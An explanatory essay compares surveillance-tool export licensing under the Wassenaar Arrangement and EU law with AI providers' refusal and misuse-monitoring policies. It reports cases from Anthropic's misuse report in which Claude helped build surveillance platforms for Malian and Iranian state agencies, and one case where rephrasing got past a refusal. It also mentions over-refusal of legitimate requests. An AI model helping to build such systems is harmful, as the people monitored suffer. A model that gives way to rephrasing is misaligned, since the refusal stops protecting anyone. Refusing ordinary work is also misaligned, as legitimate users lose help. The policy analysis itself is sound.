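# Lessons from surveillance technology export controls for model refusal policy

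## How export licences and model refusals work

Export controls on surveillance technology are laws that require a company to get its government's permission, called an export licence, before it sells certain spying tools abroad. Each licence covers a particular item going to a particular recipient. Governments began to write these rules after 2011, when reports emerged that Western companies had supplied interception systems and spyware to Arab governments that critics accused of serious human rights violations. Spyware is software secretly installed on a phone or computer to monitor it remotely and sometimes control it. AI companies now face a related choice because their models can write surveillance software and analyse the data it collects. The companies have to decide which of this work a model should refuse to do, and for which customers.

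Suppose a European company wants to sell another country's interior ministry an interception system that imitates a mobile phone tower, so that nearby phones connect to it and reveal their identity and traffic. The company may not ship the system until officials have reviewed what it does and who will run it. Now suppose a customer opens an account with an AI provider and asks the model to write software that takes phone records from mobile operators and links each number to a named person. The model writes the code or declines, usually within seconds, and no official reviews the request.

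Something close to the second request has already happened. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a single subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako working with Mali's state intelligence service, who used the company's model Claude to build a surveillance platform called Lakana 360. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks and generates a dossier on any phone number an officer submits. The evidence comes from Anthropic's own investigation, and Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) attributes its account to the company.

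### From application to delivery

Export licensing starts with classification, in which the exporter checks its product against a control list, a legal list of items that require a licence to export. The most important list for surveillance tools comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that decide by consensus which military and dual-use items to control. Dual-use items have both civilian and military or security uses. Devices that imitate phone towers have been on the list since 2012.

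Control lists describe items by technical features, so a product can do the job that worries the government and still miss the technical threshold. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the example of digital forensics tools, which extract data from seized phones and computers. At least 15 companies in the European Union seem to make them, yet EU governments reported only two licence applications for such tools in 2021 and 2022. One plausible explanation is that products fall below the threshold. Another is incomplete reporting, since only 14 member states supplied data for 2022.

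If the item is on the list, the company applies for a licence. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) lists what the application should contain: the type, quantity and value of the item, its performance characteristics, the applicant, the purchaser, the end user and the end use. The end user is whoever will operate the system, and the end use is what they will use it for. The purchaser can be a different party from the end user, because surveillance companies often sell through resellers. For intrusion tools, the authority may also want to see the contract and any safeguards built into the product. Ericsson, for example, designed its lawful interception product to limit how many people an operator can intercept at once.

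EU governments then assess the risk by looking at the human rights situation in the destination country and at its attitude towards international human rights and humanitarian law. They must refuse the licence if there is a "clear risk" that the recipient might use the item to commit or facilitate internal repression or other serious violations. The word "facilitate" matters because surveillance tools contribute to abuse less directly than weapons do. A rifle can kill a protester, while the police use an interception system to find out where the protester lives and somebody else makes the arrest. In many countries the exporter can challenge a refusal in court, and the government may then have to show how the tool would have contributed to the abuse, which is easier when the test covers facilitation.

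The EU test applies to exports to armed forces, internal security forces and similar bodies, so it might not cover a sale to a private company that runs surveillance on a state's behalf.

The licensing authority rarely decides alone. According to a 2025 report cited by Bromley and Brockmann, from the digital rights organisation Center for Democracy & Technology Europe, national officials find it particularly useful to involve the foreign ministry, the intelligence agencies and the embassy in the buyer's country. Most states can also refer a sensitive application to a senior politician. Smaller states may have no embassy in that country and no staff who understand the product.

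Approval can come with conditions, usually set out in an end-user certificate. This document identifies the goods and their final operator and commits that operator to restrictions. It might forbid re-export to another country or transfer to another agency, or limit how and where the operator may use the system. The EU has agreed on standard elements for certificates that accompany small arms, but no equivalent template exists for intrusion tools.

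After delivery, the exporting state can watch the press for reports of diversion, ask its embassies to do the same, and require the exporter to report suspected cases. None of these indirect checks shows the authority whose phones the ministry is intercepting.

### Lists, catch-alls, embargoes and sanctions

The procedure above is a list-based control, which requires a licence because of what the item is. If the company's engineers alter the system until it no longer meets the technical description, a catch-all control can still apply. Catch-all controls require a licence for an unlisted item because of its likely use or user. Typically, the authority tells the exporter that it needs a licence, or the exporter reports a suspicion to the authority. Unlike list-based controls, catch-all controls therefore depend on the authority or the exporter knowing something about the buyer.

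An embargo restricts transfers to a whole country or to certain recipients within it. The EU has restricted exports of interception and monitoring equipment to Iran and Syria since 2011, and later extended similar measures to Myanmar, Venezuela, Belarus and Russia. Companies still apply for a licence under these rules, and member states must refuse it if they find a prohibited use or recipient.

Embargoes are one type of sanction. Others include asset freezes, travel bans and banking restrictions. Sanctions can target sellers as well as buyers. In 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned people and companies tied to Intellexa, a consortium that sells spyware, for their part in developing and distributing it, and could do so without tying the sanctions to a particular shipment.

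The US Entity List names foreign parties to whom exports require a licence, which the Commerce Department usually refuses. American law treats the list as an export control, but other jurisdictions would call much the same measure a sanction. Many governments care about the distinction because sanctions are more openly political and states disagree about them more.

### What counts as a surveillance tool, and who makes it

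Bromley and Maletta use the term cyber-surveillance tools for hardware and software that agencies, or network operators acting for them, use to covertly monitor, extract, collect or analyse communications data. They divide these tools into seven categories. Four are used for lawful interception and data retention, in which the state generally gets data from the communications network. The other three compromise a phone or computer, with or without physical access to it. The table lists the categories and how many companies they found making tools in each.

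| Category | What it does | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful interception systems | Let network operators supply users' communications data to police and intelligence agencies | 39 |
| Data retention systems | Let network operators store records about their users for possible later handover | 11 |
| Network surveillance systems | Intercept and collect data as it crosses an internet network | 22 |
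| Monitoring centres | Collect, store and analyse communications data from several sources | 41 |
| Mobile phone interception equipment | Tracks, identifies, intercepts and records phones remotely | 48 |
| Digital forensics systems | Retrieve and analyse data stored on devices and networks | 53 |
| Spyware | Monitors a device remotely without detection, and sometimes controls it | 43 |

The total is 188 companies in 31 states, but the column adds up to more because many companies make more than one kind of tool. Seven states (China, Germany, Israel, Italy, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) host 65 per cent of the companies. Spyware makers are even more concentrated. There are 43 of them in 18 states, and 25 are in Israel, Italy and India.

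The count covers companies active in August 2025 and locates each by its main place of production. Bromley and Maletta warn that it is incomplete and probably skewed, because there is far more public material on European and North American firms than on Chinese and Russian ones. The ten Chinese companies on the map are therefore best treated as a minimum. They calculate that 95 per cent of the companies are in states that apply the Wassenaar list, but only 68 per cent are in states that have committed themselves to using export controls against human rights abuses. A company can therefore need a licence from a state that has made no commitment to consider human rights when it judges the buyer.

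The seven categories leave out face recognition, other biometric tools and social media analytics, which SIPRI calls overt surveillance. Bromley and Maletta exclude these tools mainly because export controls have not focused on them. The European Parliament and campaign groups have asked for controls on some of them, and the United States proposed a licence requirement for certain face recognition systems in July 2024. Most states have held back from such controls because they fear disrupting trade in legitimate cybersecurity products.

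The legal line between overt and covert surveillance is less clear than the word "overt" suggests. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) treat surveillance as covert when the people concerned cannot objectively expect it, and so cannot avoid it or adjust their behaviour. Cameras that film a public square fall outside the EU definition of cyber-surveillance items because they do not take data from an information or telecommunications system. Face recognition software that analyses stored video could fall inside it if the software was designed mainly for covert surveillance. Even surveillance in a public place can be covert if someone diverts the data to a purpose that the people filmed do not know about.

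Much of the surveillance work that Anthropic found on its own service would fall on or beyond this line. Several of the operations fed Claude batches of social media posts and asked for the authors' locations or political leanings. Lakana 360, by contrast, would have looked much like a monitoring centre if a foreign company had built it and sold it to Mali as a finished product.

### Where an AI provider can intervene

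A model provider, a company that trains an AI model and offers it to others, can stop such work at four points. Anthropic's documents are a useful example because they cover all four.

The earliest check is at the account level. An archived version of Anthropic's terms requires customers to be at least 18, give correct account information and not share their login or access keys. The company also has a Supported Regions Policy, separate from its rules on use. These requirements are much less demanding than a licence application, and determined customers get past them. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units it linked to Iranian security agencies, partly for breaching the regional policy, but the units had already used Claude to build surveillance tools.

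Once a customer has an account, the usage policy governs what they may do with it. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage Policy Update* keeps restrictions on surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring. A mid-2026 copy of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows contracts with certain government customers to adapt the restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal authority, if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate.

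A model decides whether to refuse based on the customer's words, perhaps some files and earlier messages, and seldom any proof of who is asking. It can over-refuse, declining a legitimate request such as a telecoms engineer's question about call records. It can also help when it should refuse. In the Iranian case, Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but did not refuse many of the requests to build surveillance software. It is often harder to tell the purpose of a request for code than of a request for a dossier. A customer can also rephrase a refused request, which worked in at least one of Anthropic's cases.

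A provider can monitor for misuse that single requests do not reveal by searching for patterns across many sessions or accounts and by following up on outside information. Anthropic, for example, found one Kenyan influence operation after a tip from its competitor OpenAI. An influence operation is a campaign that tries to sway opinion by hiding who is behind it or faking support. When an investigation confirms misuse, the provider can close the account, which is the last of its four options. It may also share what it has learned with other companies and the authorities.

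Closing an account ends access to the model but leaves the user with what the model has already produced. The Malian platform runs on local machines with a local AI model, and Anthropic acknowledges that its ban disrupted the consultant's design work but not the deployed system.

### Limits of the comparison

Unlike a state, a provider has no embassies to consult about a buyer and cannot prosecute a customer who lies. It decides under its own policy and contracts, whereas a licensing authority must apply criteria that a legislature or treaty body has written and that a court may review. However, export controls apply only when a surveillance tool crosses a border, while a provider's rules can also apply to domestic customers, including its own government.

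Export licences and model refusals also apply to different kinds of product. The surveillance tools on the Wassenaar list are labelled "dual-use", but Bromley and Maletta consider "single-use" more accurate because manufacturers design them solely for police and intelligence agencies. An official who classifies a phone-tower imitator therefore learns most of what there is to know about its function. Classifying a general-purpose model reveals almost nothing about its function, because the same model writes billing software and interception software, and the code that matches phone numbers to subscribers may be nearly identical in both. EU law generally excludes items for purely commercial uses, such as billing, from its cyber-surveillance controls. A model provider that wants to draw the same distinction has to do so request by request.

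When a model is hosted, it stays on the provider's servers and customers send requests to it. The provider can examine those requests as they arrive and cut off a customer halfway through a project, whereas a company that ships an interception system to a foreign ministry may never learn how the ministry used it. Some surveillance vendors now host their software too, and states disagree about whether giving a foreign customer access to it counts as an export. Providers can't monitor or cut off use of open-weight models in this way, because anyone can download the parameters and run the model independently.

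## Surveillance sales exposed and the first controls, 2011 to 2013

Before 2011 the Wassenaar control list had no specific category for surveillance tools. The EU's 2009 regulation on dual-use exports incorporated that list and so had the same gap, according to Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026).

Some lawful interception and data retention systems needed a licence anyway, because the list covered systems that used encryption of a certain standard or could decrypt encrypted data. Britain reportedly used encryption rules in 2012 to control exports of the spyware FinFisher. But the strength of a product's encryption does not show whose messages the buyer will read. In a 2015 paper for the digital rights group Access Now, *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, Anderson argues that surveillance controls based on encryption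 would work very badly.

The United States also had an older export rule on eavesdropping devices, which came closer to the real concern. Its wording, copied from federal wiretapping law, covers equipment whose design makes it "primarily useful for surreptitious listening", even if the equipment also has innocent uses. In principle that wording could cover spyware, and in 2014 the FBI began pursuing the makers of phone-monitoring apps such as StealthGenie under the wiretapping law. But Anderson found no sign that the Commerce Department had used the export rule to control spyware exports.

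### The sales that came to light

In 2007 the French company Amesys signed a contract to supply Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya with EAGLE, a system that intercepts and analyses communications. No entry on the control list described such a system, so Amesys would probably have needed a licence only if the encryption rules applied.

The sale became public in 2011. Carnegie Endowment's *Internet Freedom and Export Controls* (2016) recounts that when Arab governments fell that year, their archives opened and exposed their dealings with Western suppliers. The Wall Street Journal and WikiLeaks published information on Amesys's role in equipping Libyan intelligence, and the company then acknowledged the deal. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary, Amesys defended the sale by saying that France and the West were reaching out to Libya at the time, after Gaddafi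 had visited President Nicolas Sarkozy in Paris.

This defence leaves open what Amesys knew about its customer, but it points to a weakness in licensing. Anderson notes that the suppliers to Egypt, Syria and Libya all signed their contracts while relations with those countries were good and improving. A French official who reviewed the EAGLE sale in 2007 might well have approved it.

Two human rights groups, FIDH and the French Ligue des droits de l'Homme, filed a criminal complaint against Amesys in October 2011, accusing the company of complicity in torture. The case therefore concerns how Libya's security services used EAGLE and the company's part in that, rather than export law. The Paris prosecutor saw too little evidence to investigate, but an investigating judge went ahead in May 2012. Libyan victims then told the judges how the security services had monitored them before arresting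 and torturing them. Dozens of documents from Gaddafi's security services emerged in 2016 and reportedly show extensive use of the Amesys technology to track and arrest opponents.

The judges charged the company, two executives and two employees in 2021. In November 2022 an appeals court upheld the charges against the company and the executives but dismissed those against the employees. The judges then saw no need for an expert to establish what EAGLE could technically do. The defence and the prosecutor appealed, and an expert reported in March 2025. A licensing authority would have asked what the system could do before it left France.

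The judges completed their investigation on 18 September 2025. According to TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2026*, the prosecutor still had to make a formal recommendation before the judges decided whether to order a trial or dismiss the case. Human Rights Watch described the case as ongoing in May 2026, more than 14 years after the complaint, and reported that the executives deny the charges. A separate case concerns sales to Egypt by Nexa Technologies, the company Amesys later became. VOA's *Spyware Charges Against French Company Dropped* reports that a Paris appeals court quashed the charges against Nexa's chairman and chief executive but let the investigation continue.

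Bahrain's government survived the uprisings, and the press exposed the surveillance sales there. In August 2011 Bloomberg linked Nokia Siemens to routine torture in the country. Bromley and Maletta cite the report among those that began the debate. As with Libya, the control list had no specific entry for monitoring systems. Anderson later named a Siemens intelligence platform among the products that deserved close scrutiny under the 2013 rules, but did not connect it to Bahrain.

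The Italian company Area SpA had a contract with the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment for a system to monitor internet traffic and mobile subscribers. Machines from the French company Qosmos would inspect the traffic, and software from the German company Utimaco would store the results. Area's own MCR Studio would search those results for direct and indirect relationships between people.

In November 2011 the Italian press reported that Area was pulling out. The control list had no entry for the system as a whole, but American law restricted at least some of the technology. In 2014 Area agreed to pay a $100,000 penalty to the United States for unlawfully exporting technology to Syria. Anderson warns that equipment a supplier has already shipped remains available for abuse after the supplier withdraws.

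Syria also used proxy devices made by the American company Blue Coat. Network operators in many countries use these devices to store copies of web content and block security threats, but governments can also use them for censorship and surveillance. Blue Coat's devices were meant for smaller networks, and Anderson treats the Syrian installation as evidence that a state can combine them to cover a much larger one. He adds that information about what surveillance equipment can do is scarce, and comes more often from journalists describing its use by repressive states than from manufacturers. No control-list entry for surveillance covered the Blue Coat devices in 2011, and on Anderson's reading the 2013 entry does not cover them either, so any restriction had to come mainly from rules about Syria itself.

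### Bans for Iran and Syria

The EU adopted such rules in two regulations, for Syria on 18 January 2012 and for Iran on 23 March 2012. The United States also imposed sanctions aimed at what it called "sensitive technologies". According to Anderson, both the European and American measures targeted equipment instrumental to internet censorship and surveillance, a much broader category than any later entry on the control list.

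Governments can more easily write a broad ban for one destination than a broad control list. A control list applies to an item almost wherever it goes, so a loosely worded entry for network equipment would make manufacturers apply for licences to sell to Japan as well as to Syria, while competitors outside the Wassenaar Arrangement kept selling freely. Under a ban on sales to Syria, manufacturers lose only the Syrian market, so governments can include ordinary equipment that they would never put on a general list.

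However, governments first have to agree to ban exports to a country, and they usually do so after its abuses have become notorious. The EU restricted surveillance exports to Syria only after Area had signed its contract. A destination ban would also have missed the EAGLE sale in 2007, when France was courting Gaddafi. A control list at least makes exporters apply for permission before a government's abuses are widely known.

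### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

France and Britain had drawn particular criticism for allowing surveillance exports to authoritarian governments, and each proposed an addition to the Wassenaar list. Any participating state can propose one, but every other state has to accept it. In December 2013 the 41 participating states, including Russia and the United States, agreed to add two entries, one for internet surveillance systems and one for intrusion software.

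The arrangement is voluntary, so an agreed entry has legal force in a state only once that state writes it into its own law. *Data, Interrupted* (Maurer and Diamond, 2015) reports that the EU did this for all its members at once, with effect from the start of 2015. But member states still decide which licences to grant, so two European companies with the same product and the same customer can get different decisions.

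Wassenaar members can't veto each other's exports. This was a deliberate change from COCOM, its Cold War predecessor, whose members could block one another's sales. Wassenaar members share information about licences they have refused for sales to countries outside the arrangement, but other members can still approve similar sales. Wassenaar also does not target any particular state or group of states.

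However, Bromley and Maletta count at least 22 non-members, including Israel, that apply the Wassenaar control list. A definition agreed at Wassenaar can therefore spread quickly, though without a shared judgement about who may buy.

The arrangement's stated purpose is to prevent "destabilizing accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods. Its criteria for listing dual-use goods concern their importance to military capabilities, so a system for reading dissidents' email fits poorly. The Carnegie testimony describes the 2013 additions as a precedent because they brought human rights into the arrangement, but they did not change its purpose.

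Consensus also makes the list slow to change. Agreeing on controls for important new technologies has reportedly become harder since Russia, which is still a member, launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

### The entries on phones and internet traffic

The 2012 entry 5.A.1.f covers equipment for intercepting or jamming mobile communications, including phone-tower imitators and devices that create fake Wi-Fi hotspots for surveillance. It also covers certain items specially designed for deep packet inspection, the examination of the content of internet traffic as well as its addresses. Governments had their own reasons to worry about this equipment. The United States, for example, has pointed to the use of phone-tower imitators to steal government and commercial secrets.

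The 2013 entry on internet surveillance, 5.A.1.j, is much more demanding. A system needs a licence under it only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It operates on a "carrier class" network, such as a national internet backbone. A home or office network would be too small.
2. It analyses traffic at the application layer, where the content of emails, web pages and internet calls can be found.
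3. It extracts selected content and metadata, such as messages, attachments, voice and video.
4. It indexes what it has extracted.
5. Its makers specially designed it to search by "hard selectors", which are details tied to a person, such as a name, email address, phone number or group affiliation.
6. They also specially designed it to map the network of relationships around a person or group.

Even then, the entry exempts systems specially designed for marketing or for managing the quality of a network's service. The legal term "specially designed" narrows the entry further. Roughly, a product must have properties that are particularly responsible for the controlled function, so the entry is less likely to cover a product that someone could merely adapt to that function.

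A lot of ordinary network equipment inspects content, and much of it can search for personal identifiers. Anderson considers the sixth condition, relationship mapping, the most restrictive. This sophisticated function distinguishes products sold for intelligence work. A standard lawful interception system can deliver a suspect's calls to the police without it. The table shows how he applies the entry to some of the products in the Libyan and Syrian cases and to two advertising systems.

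| Product | What it does | Does the 2013 entry cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amesys EAGLE | Intercepts communications and analyses the data | Yes |
| Area MCR Studio | Finds relationships between people in collected data | Probably |
| Qosmos ixMachine | Inspects and classifies network traffic | No, because of the service-quality exemption |
| Utimaco LIMS | Manages and stores intercepted communications | No, because it does not map relationships |
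| Blue Coat proxies | Store and filter web traffic | No, because they do not map relationships |
| Phorm and NebuAd | Inspect traffic to target advertising | No, because of the marketing exemption |

Three of the four products in the table that Syria used or was due to receive fall outside the entry. In the Area project, MCR Studio was probably the only part that would have needed a licence, and Anderson doubts that the entry would cover the installation without it. If MCR Studio were left out, the buyer could get its function elsewhere. For example, Utimaco's brochure for its data retention product promoted exporting records to an IBM program that maps relationships.

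If an export control covers only products that meet every condition in its definition, a supplier can avoid the control by leaving out one function and letting the customer add it later. An AI provider that judges requests one at a time has a similar problem, because a customer can ask for software that collects traffic in one session and software that maps relationships in another.

The first condition is also unclear, because the entry does not define "carrier class" beyond the example of a national backbone. States have been moving interception away from international links and closer to the companies that connect households, and Anderson wants authorities to treat those companies' networks as carrier class too. He also expects arguments over firms such as Narus and Glimmerglass, which have sold similar technology to businesses for detecting attacks and insider threats. He thinks such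 products still fall under the entry if their design includes the indexing and mapping functions, whatever the customer intends.

The exemptions worry Anderson less. A surveillance company could relabel its product as a marketing or traffic-management tool, but such tools rarely need detailed records about individuals and don't need a connection to the system that handles police warrants. He therefore recommends that officials check the supplier's sales brochures and other customers as well as the technical specification. Brochures for the products he reviewed openly advertised "target development" and intelligence gathering. The makers also tailor these systems to each customer's network and support them after the sale, so they cannot easily claim not to know where the equipment went.

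The narrow wording seems to have limited opposition. Makers of routers and filtering devices had little reason to object because the entry did not cover their products, and the systems it did cover had few buyers apart from governments and telecoms operators. Maurer and Diamond found that much of the publicised argument over the 2013 additions concerned undisclosed software flaws, which security researchers find and trade. That argument arose from the other entry, on intrusion software, whose broader wording alarmed the researchers and large technology companies.

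## The dispute over defining intrusion software, 2013 to 2021

The negotiators who added intrusion software to the Wassenaar list in 2013 wanted to restrict the sale of commercial spyware such as FinFisher. Experts involved in the talks told Just Security, an online forum on law and security policy, that they did not mean to restrict exploits or rootkits, which researchers often use for legitimate work. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and a rootkit is code that hides an intruder's presence on a machine. Spyware can contain both, so the drafters needed wording that would cover commercial spyware without also covering researchers' code.

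### What the entry controls

The drafters defined intrusion software and then put the licence requirement on the systems that produce and run it. Software meets the definition only if its makers specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also do at least one of the following:

- extract data from the device, or modify data on it
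- modify the "standard execution path" of a program so that the program runs instructions from outside

Three linked entries set out what needs a licence:

- 4.A.5 covers systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software.
- 4.D.4 covers software for the same functions.
- 4.E.1.c covers technology for developing intrusion software. In export law, "technology" means technical knowledge, such as designs and instructions.

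If the police infect a journalist's phone, the program on the phone is intrusion software, which the list does not control. The list does control the system at police headquarters used to build the program, send it to the phone and operate it, so a foreign supplier would need a licence to sell that system to the police.

A British official, John King, gave two reasons for this approach in *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017), a set of Wassenaar Arrangement slides: each instance of intrusion software is different, and if the list controlled the software itself, any infected device could become an export violation. The journalist, for example, might then break the law by taking the infected phone abroad.

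The drafters also excluded debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, and programs that owners install to track lost devices. Anything "in the public domain", meaning available without restrictions on passing it on, needs no licence either.

However, 4.E.1.c weakened these protections. A researcher could send a sample of spyware to a colleague abroad without a licence, but might need one to explain how to write it.

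### The researchers' objections

Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) made the researchers' case in the most detail, in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software … Put Security Research and Defense at Risk*. They supported the aim of protecting dissidents from surveillance, but objected that the definition describes common programming techniques and confuses them with one of their uses.

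Hooking, for example, means intercepting a program's functions and redirecting them through other code. Microsoft's Detours library does this by rewriting functions in memory. Software companies use Detours to debug, monitor and patch programs, while malware authors use it to insert their own code. BlackIce, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by altering the operating system's execution path when Microsoft offered no equivalent protection.

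The wording on protective countermeasures causes similar trouble. Modern operating systems load software at randomised locations in memory so that attackers cannot predict where to find it. An engineer patching a running server may need to scan the memory for those locations, which arguably defeats the countermeasure. People also defeat a countermeasure when they remove the manufacturer's restrictions from their own phones.

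One of the weaker examples comes from Bratus and colleagues, who point out that Firefox had more than ten thousand add-ons, which change how the browser runs. An ordinary add-on does not hide from monitoring tools or defeat protections, so it would not meet the whole definition. Bratus (2015) partly answers this objection in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, arguing that defenders gain little from studying attacks that existing protections already stop, so the attacks worth studying are the ones that get past those protections.

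The list left intrusion software itself uncontrolled, but this did not reassure the researchers, because they make progress by automating their work. In automatic exploit generation, a program searches other software for flaws and writes working exploits for as many as it can. Each exploit proves that a flaw is dangerous and helps developers decide what to fix first. The entries control tools that generate intrusion software, so they cover a program of this kind. Bratus and colleagues add that programmers routinely move functions from finished programs into libraries and development tools, so the line between an uncontrolled program and a controlled tool keeps shifting.

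Bratus's 2015 note also identifies a flaw in the logic of the definition. The drafters wanted to describe what software does without referring to anyone's intent. But nothing in a program's code shows which execution path is "standard". The word can only mean the path that the program's developers intended, and developers sometimes decide that a feature was a mistake more than 20 years after they wrote it. The definition therefore still depends on the intent of the people who wrote the attacked program, though not on that of the spyware's seller or buyer.

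Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead. Roughly, this is software designed to transmit data it did not create, without informed permission from the data's creator or from a user or administrator of the system. They reasoned that surveillance cannot succeed unless the data reaches the people spying. Online shops and phone apps would not be controlled, because their users supply the data or approve its collection.

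This proposal is closer to the harm the negotiators worried about, and it would exclude hooking and patching tools that send nothing out. But permission often depends on how someone installs a program rather than on how its makers designed it. An employer can monitor its own phones with the same software that a police force secretly installs on someone else's. The proposal also leaves out software that plants false evidence on a computer without transmitting anything. The Wassenaar definition covers such software because it includes modifying data.

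### The American proposal of 2015

The US Commerce Department published its version of the 2013 wording on 20 May 2015, after the EU had already added the wording to its own list. According to the Carnegie Endowment testimony, the department usually needs about six months to adopt Wassenaar changes, but this time it took nearly three times as long. It also issued a proposal for comment rather than its usual final rule.

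The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada. The bureau, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, stated that the entries covered penetration-testing products, which security firms use to find weak points in a client's systems by attacking them with permission. It also counted proprietary research on vulnerabilities as controlled technology. Companies would have lost an exception that let them export many of these products under the encryption rules, and the bureau could have demanded the products' source code.

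The American proposal set a presumption of refusal for products that had or supported rootkit or "zero-day" capabilities. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The 2013 negotiators had told Just Security that they did not want to restrict exploits and rootkits, so on this point the proposal was stricter than the agreement it was meant to carry out.

The bureau admitted it did not know what effect the rule would have. It received almost 300 comments, and many commenters argued that the entries covered more than the drafters intended, that licensing would burden legitimate business, and that the technology control could cripple security research. Google, Cisco and Symantec opposed the proposal. Microsoft argued that licence reviews would slow the response to attacks. Sharing an exploit with a foreign colleague might have required a licence, even inside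 the United States, because American law can treat giving technology to a foreign national as an export.

Some of the criticism came from groups that had campaigned for controls. Privacy International warned in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* that the wording lacked strong and clear protections for security research. Commerce officials replied that they did not intend to limit such research and published answers to common questions. Bratus (2015) wrote in a comment sent to the bureau on 20 July that these answers did not fix the proposal's breadth or ambiguity.

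Researchers had historical reasons to distrust official assurances. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition, and the FBI investigated Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, for exporting it without a licence. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, also compare the 2013 amendments to the encryption controls, and complain that governments drafted the amendments without much public debate. Security researchers had little chance to object until a national authority tried to apply the text to them.

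### What the negotiators changed in 2016 and 2017

The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal. On 1 March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announced that the United States had asked the other Wassenaar states to delete the control on technology for developing intrusion software. She also promised further talks about the remaining entries. The American delegation took technical experts from the security community to the negotiations.

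The Wassenaar states made their first change at the December 2016 meeting, when they replaced "operation" and "communication with" in 4.A.5 and 4.D.4. The entries now cover systems for the "generation, command and control, or delivery" of intrusion software, which is a narrower category. For example, defenders sometimes count infections by running a server that infected machines contact, and such a server communicates with intrusion software without commanding it.

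Sources disagree about when this change was made. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, reports that the American team failed to win it in 2016 and succeeded in 2017. But the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes*, dated 17 February 2017, lists both entries among those amended in 2016, and King's slides from July 2017 already show the new wording.

At the December 2017 meeting the states added exemptions, which the December edition of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) records. Software limited to basic updates no longer falls under 4.D.4. The technology controls no longer apply to two activities:

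- Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to get it fixed.
- Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with the people responsible for dealing with it.

A further note preserves the right of national authorities to check that people who rely on these exemptions qualify for them.

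The United States did not get the deletion Pritzker had asked for, and the definition of intrusion software did not change. Unlike the definition, the exemptions depend on why someone shares the information and who receives it. The same technical document about a software flaw can be exempt when a researcher sends it to Microsoft but controlled when the researcher sells it to a spyware company. A researcher who shares it with a colleague out of curiosity may not qualify for an exemption, because the colleague isn't responsible for fixing the flaw.

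### Four products under the old and new wording

The table applies the two versions to a spyware command server, a penetration-testing framework, a vulnerability report and a phone-extraction tool. The framework and the report each have two rows because the answer depends on the method of release or the recipient.

| Product | 2013 wording | After the 2016 and 2017 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Server that controls spyware on people's phones | Covered | Covered |
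| Commercial penetration-testing framework | Covered | Covered |
| Open-source penetration-testing framework | Not covered, because it is in the public domain | Not covered |
| Vulnerability report with instructions for an exploit, sent to the software's maker | Possibly covered, as technology | Not covered, because this is vulnerability disclosure |
| The same report, sold to a spyware company | Possibly covered, as technology | Possibly covered |
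| Tool that extracts data from a seized phone | Covered only if it delivers or operates intrusion software | Covered here only if it delivers or commands intrusion software, but a separate entry may apply from 2019 |

The spyware server and the commercial testing framework get the same result in both columns. Each can build an exploit, send it to a target and send commands to the machine it has broken into. King's slides list a malware toolkit for police and penetration-testing software side by side as examples of controlled items. The testing company's client has agreed to the attack, but neither version of 4.A.5 mentions consent.

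Whether vulnerability reports needed a licence depended largely on who interpreted the 2013 text. King's slides listed bug bounty reports, which companies pay researchers to submit about flaws in their products, among the items that need no licence. But the American proposal counted proprietary vulnerability research as controlled technology. The 2017 exemption settled the question for reports sent to someone who can fix the flaw.

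The extraction tool fits the definition badly. Police typically connect such a tool to a seized phone, get past the lock and copy the phone's contents. Some tools may do this by running an exploit on the phone. But the Wassenaar text defines "protective countermeasures" as techniques that ensure the safe execution of code, and a passcode does not obviously do that.

### The 2019 entries and products that fall outside them

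In December 2019 the Wassenaar states added an entry for digital forensics tools of this kind. The Commerce Department explained in the Federal Register (2020) that armed forces increasingly use them to get urgent information from devices found on the battlefield. American exporters had to comply from 5 October 2020.

A tool needs a licence under this entry if it both circumvents a device's authentication or authorisation controls and extracts raw data. The department listed what this leaves out:

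- tools that copy only data with no protection at all
- test equipment and system administrators' tools
- tools that shops use to unlock phones
- tools limited to simple user data, such as contacts, photos and videos

The drafters seem to have learned from the intrusion software dispute. The entry covers a narrow function. The American version also exempts the underlying technology, because the techniques are well known and defenders share them when responding to attacks.

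However, a narrow definition can leave out products that do the same harm. If officers force a detained protester to unlock a phone, they do not need a tool that defeats the lock. They could use a product that copies only contacts and photos to find out who else took part in the protest, and the product's maker would not need a licence under this entry. Because the threshold is based on technical difficulty, it reflects military value reasonably well but is a poor guide to the danger the protester faces.

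Companies and researchers protest when a control-list entry is so broad that it burdens them, as they did in 2015. An entry that is too narrow is less likely to draw protest, because nobody has to apply for a licence and the people whose phones the police copy are unlikely to know that the entry exists.

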